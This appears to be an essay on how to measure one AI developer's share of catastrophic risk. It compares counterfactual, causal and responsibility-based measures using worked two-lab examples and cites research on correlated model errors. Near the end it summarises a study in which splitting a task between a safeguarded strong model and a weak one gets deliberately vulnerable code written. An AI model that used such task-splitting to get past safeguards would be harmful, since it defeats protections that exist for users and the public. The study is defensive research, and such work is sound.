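# How to measure one AI developer's own contribution to catastrophic risk

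## The question and the rival measures

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are developing AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. People disagree about how large this risk is, and even if they agreed on the total, they would still disagree about how much of it any one company is responsible for. A company can point out that the risk would be nearly as great without it, because its rivals would carry on. A critic can answer that the company's own system may still cause the catastrophe. Both can be right, because they are referring to different quantities. The choice between these quantities matters most to people who think that morality limits the risk one party may impose on others, regardless of what other developers do.

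A thought experiment by the mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates why many people do think so. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. He sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case. The stakes are far larger on both sides, since the gain is a hugely useful product rather than five minutes, and the possible loss is eight billion lives rather than four. Finally, the driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Altman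 has asked hardly any of the people whose lives are at risk.

Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. His argument about the stakes seems less clear-cut than he suggests, since a larger benefit is on its face a reason to accept more risk. His point about permission is stronger, though he doubts that informed consent in the medical sense can apply to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, no such project could go ahead. He asks for democratic consent instead.

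The two cases also differ in a way Häggström does not list. If the taxi driver stays put, the passengers are safe, but if Altman had held GPT-5 back, other companies would still have been building similar systems. Häggström mentions the thought that "someone else will" do it anyway as one reason the companies keep going, and he replies that explaining a behaviour does not excuse it. That seems right, but it does not settle how much risk a developer imposes when someone else really would build the system.

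### Imposing a risk, and rules against it

Imposing a risk means exposing other people to a chance of serious harm, usually without their consent. It can be wrong even if no harm follows. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim. The chamber is empty and the victim never finds out. Most people would still say the shooter violated the victim's rights, and that a bystander would have been justified in using force to prevent it.

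A right against all risk would be too broad, because almost everything people do imposes some risk. In Smith's example, making toast has a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, but the neighbour has no right against it. Smith doubts that limiting the right to risks above some threshold solves the problem. Suppose the shooter picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a sleeping stranger. The risk is one in 600,000, which is below a threshold of, say, one in 500,000, but firing still seems seriously wrong.

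Thresholds also fail to account for how small risks add up. Smith borrows a case in which a man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then faces a one-in-a-thousand risk, or in a river with a million people downstream, who then face a one-in-a-million risk each. A threshold between those figures rules out only the pond, although dumping in the river has a more than 60% chance of harming someone. AI risk is not only spread over many victims, as in the river case, but also comes from many sources. Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström argues that if 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable again for GPT-6, and for each new model from every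 other company. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the cumulative probability of extinction would pass one half with the 35th release.

A *constraint* is a moral rule that forbids an act even when the act would lead to a better outcome overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard example of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Killing the patient would save more lives, but nearly everyone condemns it. Such constraints are usually *agent-relative*, meaning that each agent must не kill, rather than minimise the total number of killings. On familiar versions of the view, a person may not commit such a wrong even to stop others from committing several of the same kind. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) reports that some philosophers allow a constraint to be overridden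 when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. This exception is awkward in the case of AI, because a developer who joins the race hoping to make it safer will say that it is doing so to avoid catastrophe.

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether any moral constraint forbids building dangerous AI or helping those who build it. *What Deontological Bars?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes why some of them worry about backing the least irresponsible company. If one company's product is 90% likely to end in disaster and another's is 80% likely to, supporting the second company can feel like endorsing evil. The essay tentatively concludes that no constraint forbids this support, because the norm against supporting AI companies has already broken down. Its author concedes that the same reasoning would also permit taking a job as a slightly less brutal concentration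 camp guard.

If there is an agent-relative constraint against imposing grave risk, however, each developer has to know which risk counts as its own. Someone who only wanted to minimise the danger to the world could skip this question and compare the total risk under each option. But Burri (2022) observes in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* that many moral theories make permissibility depend on the size of the risk an individual agent imposes. Applying those theories requires a figure for the risk that agent imposes.

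Deontologists have long faced a version of this problem with harms that are certain. If what matters is that a person does no wrong themselves, they must be able to tell which harms count as their own doing. The *Deontological Ethics* entry lists several proposed limits. On some views, a person who only enables another's killing does not kill, and neither does a person who only speeds up a death that was about to happen anyway, such as a climber who cuts the rope on a falling companion who would otherwise drag both down. Critics reply that such distinctions make no moral difference, or that nobody can draw them clearly. A developer who says that a rival would have built the same thing six months later is making an argument similar to the one in the rope case, though the two cases may not be comparable.

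### Five quantities

All the probabilities below are those that the evidence supports, given what one can reasonably expect the agent to know. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, consider probabilities of this kind relevant to judgements of recklessness. A person who fires into a crowded street acts recklessly even if a perfect ballistics expert could have foreseen that the bullet would miss.

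*Total risk* is the probability that a catastrophe happens, whichever developer's system causes it.

Total risk = P(catastrophe)

This figure covers the whole field. The other four measures produce a figure for one developer, either from this figure or without it.

*Counterfactual difference* is the change that the developer's action makes to the total.

Counterfactual difference = total risk if the developer acts − total risk if it does not

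It can be zero, and it can be negative. The idea is close to a common definition of risking harm. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, takes it to mean raising the likelihood of harm by more than a trivial amount. She also notes the difficulty that comes with the definition, which is to identify the *baseline*, the alternative situation with which one compares the act. For an AI developer the baseline might be a world in which the company never existed, or one in which it shuts down tomorrow, or one in which it releases the same model a year later, and each gives a different number. Company safety policies raise the same issue in their own vocabulary. There, "marginal risk" means added risk relative to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model, and "absolute risk" means risk with no such comparison taken off. (Authors differ on whether absolute risk covers one company's models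 or everybody's.)

Barry and Cullity start from a similar thought, that an act which worsens nobody's prospects imposes no risk, but they restrict how it applies to offsetting. In their example, people downstream drink river water that motor boats pollute. Meg uses a motor boat but runs an extractor that removes as much toxin from the river as her boat adds. They say she imposes no more risk than a neighbour who rows. Similarly, someone who emits greenhouse gases and pays for the removal of enough gas, at the right times, may impose no risk. They argue that the same defence is not available to someone who emits and pays other people not to emit, although the effect on the atmosphere might be identical. If they are right, a person's effect on the total does not settle how much risk that person has imposed.

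*Proximate-cause probability* is the chance that the developer's own system does the damage.

Proximate-cause probability = P(catastrophe happens and this developer's system directly brings it about)

Smith's account of the toaster comes close to this measure. The neighbour already runs some risk of dying in a fire, but Smith leaves out that base level and counts only the risk of a death that results from making toast. With one toaster and a low base level, it hardly matters whether one follows Smith or Placani. The measure's name could mislead, because in law "proximate cause" is the label for a second stage of inquiry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. A court first establishes that the defendant contributed causally to the outcome, usually by asking whether the outcome would have occurred but for the defendant's act. It then considers whether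 the contribution was substantial and direct enough for responsibility. The measure here has no such filter and concerns only whose system did the harm.

*Stand-alone risk* is the risk the developer's system would pose if nobody else built one.

Stand-alone risk = P(catastrophe if this developer is the only one to build)

Stand-alone risk also describes a hypothetical world, one in which the developer has no competitors. Without competitors, a company might spend more time on testing or have less money for it, so its stand-alone risk may differ from the risk its system poses during a race.

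A *causal share* is the portion of the total risk assigned to a developer, where all the portions add up to the total. The simplest rule makes each portion proportional to the developer's stand-alone risk.

Proportional share = total risk × (this developer's stand-alone risk ÷ the sum of all developers' stand-alone risks)

Legal philosophers have asked whether causal contributions come in amounts at all. Alex Kaiserman proposes grading the contributions of different causes by their relative probabilities, which is at least in the spirit of the formula. The *Causation in the Law* entry warns against automatically taking the further step of assuming a fixed total of causation, in which one party's larger share means a smaller share for someone else. For example, a gunman who pulls the trigger seems to contribute just as much to the death whether or not somebody hired him.

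### Two labs that fail independently

Now take two labs. Lab A's system would cause a catastrophe with probability 10%, and lab B's with probability 20%. The failures are independent, and neither lab's presence changes how the other behaves. The numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. There are four possibilities:

- only A's system would fail: 10% × 80% = 8%
- only B's system would fail: 90% × 20% = 18%
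- both would fail: 10% × 20% = 2%
- neither would fail: 90% × 80% = 72%

A catastrophe happens in every case but the last, so total risk is 100 − 72 = 28%.

Without lab A, only lab B is left, and total risk falls from 28% to 20%. Lab A's counterfactual difference is therefore 8 percentage points.

Its proximate-cause probability needs one more assumption, about what happens when both systems would fail. Only one of them can get there first. If each is equally likely to do so, lab A's system does the damage in all of the 8% of cases where it alone would fail and in half of the 2% where both would, which makes 8 + 1 = 9%. (If lab B's system always struck first, lab A's figure would drop to 8%, and if lab A's did, it would rise to 10%.)

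The proportional share divides the combined risk of 28% in proportion to the labs' stand-alone risks of 10% and 20%. Lab A accounts for a third of the sum of those two risks, so its share is about 9.3 percentage points. Its stand-alone risk is the 10% given in the set-up.

| Measure | Lab A | Lab B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual difference | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Proximate-cause probability | 9 | 19 | 28 |
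| Proportional share | 9.3 | 18.7 | 28 |
| Stand-alone risk | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The four measures differ only in how they count the 2% of cases in which both systems would fail. Counterfactual difference leaves those cases out for both labs, because the other lab's system would have caused the catastrophe anyway. Its column therefore adds up to 26, with two points of the total assigned to neither lab. Stand-alone risk counts those cases twice. The other two measures count them once and divide them between the labs in slightly different ways. These differences hardly matter in practice. With a limit of either 5% or 15% for a single lab, all four figures lead to the same verdict on lab A.

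The measures nearly agree only when the overlap is small, and at very high levels of risk the overlap is large even if the labs' systems fail independently. If both companies in *What Deontological Bars?* build, with risks of 80% and 90%, and their systems fail independently, total risk is 98%. The 80% company's counterfactual difference is 98 − 90 = 8 points, the same as lab A's, although its system alone is eight times as dangerous. Its proximate-cause probability is 44%, if each system is again equally likely to strike first, and its proportional share is about 46 points.

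At lower levels of risk, the measures differ only when developers are connected in some way, and real developers have many connections. Independence is a strong assumption in any kind of engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is not necessarily one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. Similarly, failures become correlated when two labs' systems share the same flaw, and the result may be *overdetermination*, when two or more causes are each enough to produce the same outcome. The measures also differ when no one developer's system would do the damage without what others add, and under *replacement*, when one lab's system takes the place of one that a rival would otherwise have built.

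### What the number is for

People want to measure an AI developer's own contribution to catastrophic risk for different purposes, and a measure that works well for one purpose could work badly for another.

One purpose is to guide a decision. A company's board may be deciding whether to train the next model, or an engineer whether to accept a job there. They have several options and must predict, among other things, what rivals will do.

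A constraint, by contrast, has to specify what a developer may not do even to get a better result, and developers have to be able to apply it to themselves before anything has gone wrong. It also has to deal with the many small risks of ordinary life. The *Risk* entry calls this the exemption problem. If people have a right that others not raise their chance of being killed, then, taken strictly, nobody may drive a car in a town where anyone else lives. One suggested solution is reciprocity, in which each person accepts some risk from other people's driving in exchange for being allowed to drive, as part of a fair system that works to everyone's advantage. It is at least doubtful that the world's population gets a fair exchange of that kind from a handful of AI companies. In any case, the entry suggests looking beyond the probability and severity of a harm to the act itself, including who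 contributes causally to the risk, how, and with what intentions.

Another possible measure is how much the developer is to blame. Barry and Cullity stress that complaints of recklessness or negligence do not depend on whether harm results, so a developer could be to blame for taking a risk that harmed no one. Blame also depends on intentions and knowledge. Two companies might impose the same risk by any of the measures above, but one could be more to blame because it hid its test results.

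The question of how to divide compensation arises only after harm has occurred, and only if the catastrophe leaves someone alive to claim and someone able to pay. Common-law courts mostly do without shares that add up to the total, though such shares may seem natural because the sum is finite. According to *Causation in the Law*, everyone who contributed substantially is by default liable to the victim for all the damages, however many others contributed.

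## Two labs whose systems share the same flaw

Suppose labs A and B train their systems by the same method, and there is a 20% chance that the method has a fatal flaw. If it does, either system alone would cause a catastrophe. If it doesn't, both systems are safe. Total risk is 20% whether one lab builds its system or both do, because the second system fails only when the first would have failed too.

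Lab A's counterfactual difference is therefore 20 − 20 = 0, and so is lab B's. Together, the counterfactual differences leave all 20 points of the total unassigned, compared with 2 points when the labs failed independently. Stand-alone risk is 20 points for each lab, or 40 in all, because it counts every catastrophe twice. If each system is equally likely to strike first, proximate-cause probability is 10 points for each lab. The proportional share is also 10 points each.

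This time, whether the labs may build depends on the measure. With a limit of 15% for a single lab, both may build under every measure except stand-alone risk. With a limit of 5%, they may build only if the measure is counterfactual difference.

Zero is the right answer if lab A's board wants to know how much safer the world would be if lab A alone stopped. But it seems to be the wrong answer to the question of how much risk lab A imposes. Suppose only one company in the world is building such a system, so its counterfactual difference is 20 points. It then divides its researchers between two subsidiaries, and each trains a system by the same method. Each subsidiary has a counterfactual difference of zero, although nobody is any safer. The company that owns them both still has a difference of 20 points, but it could reduce its own figure to zero as well by selling one of them.

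Describing the outcome more precisely would let the counterfactual approach count changes in a catastrophe's timing, but it would also count too many things as causes. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson 2004) discusses a proposal of this kind by the philosopher David Lewis, in which an act causes an event if, without the act, the event would not have happened, or would have happened at a different time or in a different way. Suppose that whichever lab's system strikes first does so six months before the other's would have. In the 10% of cases where lab A's system comes first, lab A's absence would give eight billion people six more months. That is an expected 400 million years of life, which counterfactual difference omits because it measures only whether a catastrophe happens. But as Petersson notes, Lewis's proposal would also make a cool breeze that barely alters a bullet's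 path a cause of the death. And a lab whose own system kills everyone six months sooner than they would otherwise have died seems to have done something worse than take six months from each of them.

### Acts that do harm together

Parfit (1984) explains the wrong in such cases differently. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that X and Y shoot a third person at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed the victim. In his view, an act harms someone only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Neither shot does that, since the victim would have died from the other one. Parfit argues that X and Y still act wrongly because they *together* harm the victim, who would have lived if both had acted differently. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts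 that together do harm, and overlooking this is the second of the five mistakes.

Labs A and B fit the pattern. If both refrained, total risk would fall from 20% to zero, so the pair has a counterfactual difference of 20 percentage points, although each lab's own difference is zero. On this view, each lab may be acting wrongly even if it correctly believes that stopping alone would change nothing.

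It is hard to say which set matters, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, though Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. He shows why this restriction matters with an example in which X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will kill painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life by doing something that, as a side effect, kills the poisoned victim at once and without pain. X alone is the smallest group, because Y would not have killed anyone if X had not used the poison. Y is not a member of that group and does nothing wrong.

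For the two labs, the smallest group seems to be A and B. But suppose both took their method from the same paper, and would have used a safe method if the author hadn't published the paper. The smallest group is then the author alone, and both labs drop out just as Y did. The same happens if a government could have stopped both labs and chose not to. This can't be right, because a government's failure to stop a lab doesn't make the lab innocent.

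A different problem is that there may be several smallest groups. In Parfit's example, five people stand on a platform when four would have been enough to save a hundred miners. Any two of the five could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so there are ten smallest groups. Parfit concedes that his principle needs a further claim to cover such cases.

Petersson argues that X's shot and Y's shot are each wrong because of their own causal tie to the death, and that merely participating in a set adds nothing. Each shot tends to kill, even if it makes no difference to whether the victim dies. He thinks this is also why people include the two shots in the relevant set and leave out Astaire. His account better handles the case of the government that stood by, because lab A's system could itself bring about the catastrophe, whereas the government's inaction is at most a failure to prevent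 one. But if he is right, we can tell whether lab A violates a constraint by looking at its system directly, without considering the set.

Rivals also may not be acting together at all. The philosopher J. L. Mackie suggested treating two simultaneous shots as a single cluster that causes the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law objects that hunters who don't know of each other act separately, and that philosophers can't declare them a team to save a theory. AI companies do know about one another, and each chooses its pace partly in response to the rest, but competition would be an unusual form of joint action.

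### Labs that cannot stop each other

Suppose each lab truthfully says that the other will go ahead whatever it does. In Parfit's 1984 book, this is no defence to a charge of joint harm. Both parties could say it about each other and still be acting wrongly. For coordination problems, though, Parfit adds a condition. Someone who has done the best they can, given what others do, should ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better. If they could have persuaded the group to do better, they ought to have done so. Under this second principle, a lab that could persuade its rival to stop has to try, but a lab with no influence has no such duty.

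Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, withdrew the argument about sets. He now thought the mistake had been his own, and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what a group does together. He separates what a person ought to do if they knew all the relevant facts (the objective sense) from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe (the subjective sense). In the objective sense, the two shooters together act wrongly, but neither does individually. He treats blame as a separate question, which depends on what each man knew and intended. If each meant to kill and neither knew of the other, both attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, so each act of agreeing made a difference even though neither shot did.

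The explanation based on intention does not apply to AI companies, because they are not trying to cause a catastrophe. The point about agreement applies better. If lab A's announcement that it will race makes lab B more likely to race, then lab A has affected total risk, so its counterfactual difference was not zero.

For agents who can't be sure what others will do, Parfit has an argument that needs no agreement at all. He compares two people who each choose the worse of two options to people standing in a flat valley. Neither can reach higher ground alone, but neither loses anything by setting out, and if the other happens to do the same they will both get there. As long as there is the slightest chance of that, each ought to choose the better option. For the labs, let *q* be the chance that lab B does not build, given that lab A does not. Total risk is 20% if lab A builds and 20% × (1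 − *q*) if it refrains, so

Lab A's counterfactual difference = 20% × *q*

If *q* is only one in a thousand, this comes to 0.02 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that is an expected 1.6 million deaths. In the 1984 book, Parfit warned against ignoring such small chances. He thought a nuclear engineer could rationally worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, though it may be irrational to worry about the same chance of killing one.

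The argument assumes that a lab loses nothing by stopping, which a real lab would dispute. A lab that stops gives up income and perhaps some influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. If that influence would have cut total risk by more than 0.02 points, stopping alone makes the world more dangerous. Parfit accepts this kind of reply. He says that when abstaining alone makes things slightly worse, each person does need to predict what the others will do. If a person is certain that nobody else will abstain, the only remaining question is about motives. Members of a firing squad, for example, might shoot because of their orders or to shield one another from responsibility for the killing.

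A lab with no influence over its rivals may still be morally constrained. In the draft, Parfit defends act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. He says it does not matter morally whether each shooter killed the victim, because killing is wrong only if it shortens a life. People who believe in agent-relative constraints reject that premise. They think it matters a great deal who killed whom, even when the victim was going to die anyway. They need an account of causation on which both shooters count as killers.

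### Necessary to a sufficient set

If two people each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, the but-for test that courts usually use implies that neither caused the death, because the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the most prominent fix. The legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail and called it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause of an outcome if some set of conditions that actually held was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without the act.

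In the shooting, one such set contains X's shot and the victim's position but not Y's shot. That set was sufficient for the death and would not have been without X's shot, so X's shot is a cause. By the same reasoning, Y's shot is also a cause. For the labs, one such set contains the fatal flaw and lab A's decision to build and run its system. The flaw alone harms nobody, but the two together are sufficient for the catastrophe. Lab A is therefore a cause of the catastrophe whenever the flaw exists and the systems act at the same time, and so is lab B.

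The NESS test has a yes-or-no answer, and for each lab the probability of a yes is 20%, the same as its stand-alone risk. The two probabilities add up to 40%, but that is not an objection here, because two people can each be a cause of the same death, and a constraint against killing doesn't require the number of killings to equal the number of deaths.

A weakness of the test is that nobody has said clearly what makes a set sufficient. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives an example that Wright also discusses. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, and Pamela drinks it. Before the poison can work, David shoots her dead. David's shot killed her, yet the poisoned tea and her drinking it look like a sufficient set. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern doubts that this helps, because once she drank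 the tea she was going to die whether or not she was alive at that later moment, so the first two conditions already seem sufficient. He thinks one needs an explicit model of the causal process, which shows that the poison never took effect.

This matters for the labs because two AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe at the same instant. If lab A's system causes it first, lab B is in Claire's position. Lab B's system had the same flaw and would have done the same damage, but on Wright's reading it isn't a cause. If each system is equally likely to be first, the chance that a given lab is a cause drops from 20% to 10%, which equals its proximate-cause probability. Claire still did something terrible, and so does a lab that imposes a risk, which it does before anyone knows whose system will be first.

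Whether a party counts as a cause can also depend on which options the model includes. In an example of Wright's that Halpern discusses, one polluter discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to injure someone. If the first polluter could only discharge all 15 units or none, the second is not a cause. But if the first could have discharged 4, the second's 13 units would have made the difference in that case, so the second is a cause. An AI company usually has many intermediate options, such as releasing a system to a few customers. If the model leaves these out, the company may not count as a cause even though it would under a fuller model.

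The NESS test may also count too many people as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who sells a gun to a killer who already had access to another. The sale is a necessary element of one sufficient set, so it counts as a cause, but Hart and Honoré were reluctant to call it one in any straightforward sense. A firm that rents computers to lab A would be in the same position as the gun seller. A constraint built on the test would probably need another condition to distinguish the lab from its suppliers.

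### Responsibility by degrees

Someone who finds two full causes unsatisfying may want a number between zero and one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define one by counting how far an act was from being decisive:

Degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have to occur before the outcome depended on the act. If the act is not a cause, the degree is zero. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any remaining vote for the winner became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the election had actually ended 6–5, each of the winner's six voters would have a degree of 1.

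If lab B had not built its system, the catastrophe would have depended on lab A alone. That is one change, so *k* is 1, and each lab has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for a catastrophe that both systems cause at once. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which can be calculated before the event. It is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believes or should have believed. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10. Each lab's degree of blame is 20% × 1/2, or 10 percentage points.

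That equals the proportional share, but only by coincidence. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to any fixed total, and those of the six decisive voters add up to 6. When one system strikes first, the degrees can also depend on which situations one considers. Halpern describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's degree is 0. Suzy's is 1 if one may consider a situation in which Billy throws and misses, but only 1/2 if his aim is perfect and that situation is ruled out. For the labs, the first option gives each 10 points in expectation. The second gives each 5 and leaves half of the total risk assigned to neither.

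There is some evidence that the formula describes how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested it with a game in which groups of players counted triangles. The formula predicted people's judgements about group members better than a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. Halpern mentions later work suggesting that people also consider how many different routes would have made an act decisive. He calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that responsibility might sometimes decrease faster, as 1/2 to the power *k*. Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as a theory of moral responsibility, since it leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent. They think "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

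The more serious problem for a constraint arises when other labs use the same flawed method. The table shows each lab's figures, in percentage points, when one, two or five labs use it. The rows for the NESS test and expected responsibility assume that all the systems act at once.

| Measure | A single lab | Each of two labs | Each of five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual difference | 20 | 0 | 0 |
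| Proximate-cause probability | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Proportional share | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Expected degree of responsibility | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Probability of being a cause (NESS test) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Stand-alone risk | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A 5% limit would forbid a single lab from building, and on three of these measures it would also forbid two labs from building. But it would allow five labs to build, although the public would still face a 20% chance of catastrophe. Each additional lab makes it easier for the others to comply. Constraints don't normally loosen as more people act. If it is wrong to shoot someone, it is just as wrong when other people are also aiming at them.

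A commenter made a similar point in an online discussion of how companies racing to build AI should behave. The commenter thought that a proposed principle against imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit required a deontological notion of harm, which considers each agent's actions in isolation. If three people simultaneously shoot a man in the head and he dies, the commenter suggested, each shooter is responsible for a high fraction of the harm. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each shooter a third, since two other people would have to hold their fire, and an equal split also gives a third, which most people wouldn't call a high fraction. Considering each shot in isolation would suggest assigning each shooter the whole harm, as stand-alone risk does. The commenter excluded harms that someone merely fails to prevent and harms that follow from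 an act through a long and unpredictable chain of causes. Under those exclusions, the government that stood by would not be held responsible, and perhaps neither would the author of the flawed paper.

### How often would systems fail together?

Few real cases will be as extreme as this one, in which the systems always fail together or not at all, but the measures can also differ substantially when failures only partly overlap. Suppose each lab's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if either would fail, there is a 60% chance that the other would too. Both would fail in 12% of cases, only lab A's in 8% and only lab B's in 8%, so total risk is 28%. Each lab's counterfactual difference is 8 points, its proximate-cause probability and proportional share are both 14, and its stand-alone risk is 20. If the failures were independent, the counterfactual difference would be 16 points.

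Nobody knows the true overlap for catastrophic failures, but there is evidence about ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. Looking only at errors was sensible because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

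On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if they erred at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Almost every pair exceeded the random rate. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

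Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The regression on the HELM data implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so about 74% of the time. On the other leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 percentage points. Kim and colleagues cite a separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the pattern has held for today's much stronger systems, the leading companies' models may have more errors in common than these figures suggest.

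Some of the pattern could be an artefact. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Such questions would make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors than of a weak one's. The 60% from HELM is also the wrong figure for the two labs' calculation, because it measures how alike two models' errors are when both err, not how likely one system is to fail if the other does. And picking the same wrong option in a quiz is very different from two systems both escaping human control.

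The researchers' hiring simulation comes closer to measuring joint outcomes. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Not all of that is shared error, because some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. But assuming that the models' decisions were independent would have underestimated the share of applicants with no interview by a factor of about 60.

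Shared errors also make it harder for one company's model to catch another's mistakes. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others' answers and compared the grades with the official ones. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company, but it also appeared across companies. If labs A and B each used the other's model to look for a fatal flaw in their common method, both might miss it for the same reason.

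## A catastrophe that needs several contributors

Suppose three developers each sell an AI product that is harmless on its own. Together, the three products create a 9% risk of catastrophe. If any one of them did not exist, the risk would be zero.

Any of the three developers can remove the entire risk by withdrawing its product, whereas in the case of the shared flaw, neither lab could lower the total by stopping alone. Each developer therefore has a counterfactual difference of 9 − 0 = 9 points, and the three differences sum to 27, three times the total. Stand-alone risk is zero for all three, so the proportional share is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero. Proximate-cause probability depends on whose product takes the last step. If that is always developer C's, then C's figure is 9 points and the other two developers' figures are zero.

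With a 5% limit for each developer, a regulator who measured counterfactual difference would forbid all three products, but one who measured stand-alone risk would test each product separately, find nothing wrong, and permit them all.

Each developer's figure of 9 points is correct, even though the three figures sum to 27. The blog essay *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by the votes of two judges out of three. The debater and both of those judges each made the difference, so each is responsible for the whole victory. Similarly, any one developer's withdrawal would remove 9 points. All three withdrawals together would not remove 27, because once one developer has withdrawn, the others have nothing left to remove.

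### Models that are more dangerous together

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found a similar pattern in tests of language model misuse. A strong model with good safeguards refuses malicious requests, while a weak model with poor safeguards accepts them but often lacks the skill to carry them out. Someone using both can give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to the strong model and the rest to the weak one. In one test, the models had to write code with a deliberate security hole. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time. Together, they succeeded 43% of the time. The tasks were synthetic and another AI model graded the results, but the researchers argue that such a large jump would hold up in more realistic tests.

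The models in this test are long obsolete, and the contributions were not always necessary. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% of the time with help from Claude 3 Opus. Still, the results show how the measures can differ in practice. If the success rates are treated as risks, the developer of Claude 3 Opus has a counterfactual difference of 40 points, because the rate for the first pair falls from 43% to 3% without that model. Its stand-alone risk is zero. Its proximate-cause probability is also zero, because the weak model wrote the harmful code and the strong one never produced anything malicious. The proportional share assigns all 43 points to the weak model's developer, the only one whose stand-alone risk is above zero.

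Under three of these measures, a constraint would not limit the strong model's developer. That seems too lenient if the developer knows that weak models with poor safeguards are easy to get. But it may also seem harsh to attribute 40 points to a company whose model answered innocent questions, when someone else chose to misuse the answers.

A developer's counterfactual difference also depends on when it releases its product. Jones and colleagues advise developers to keep testing a model after its release, because any new model could create a dangerous combination. In the three-product case, the first developer may release before the other two products exist. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that both will appear, its counterfactual difference is 10% × 9 = 0.9 points. The last developer knows that the other two products are already on sale, so its difference is the full 9 points. With a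 5% limit, the last developer must hold back and the first need not, although the products contribute equally to the danger, so each developer has a reason to release early.

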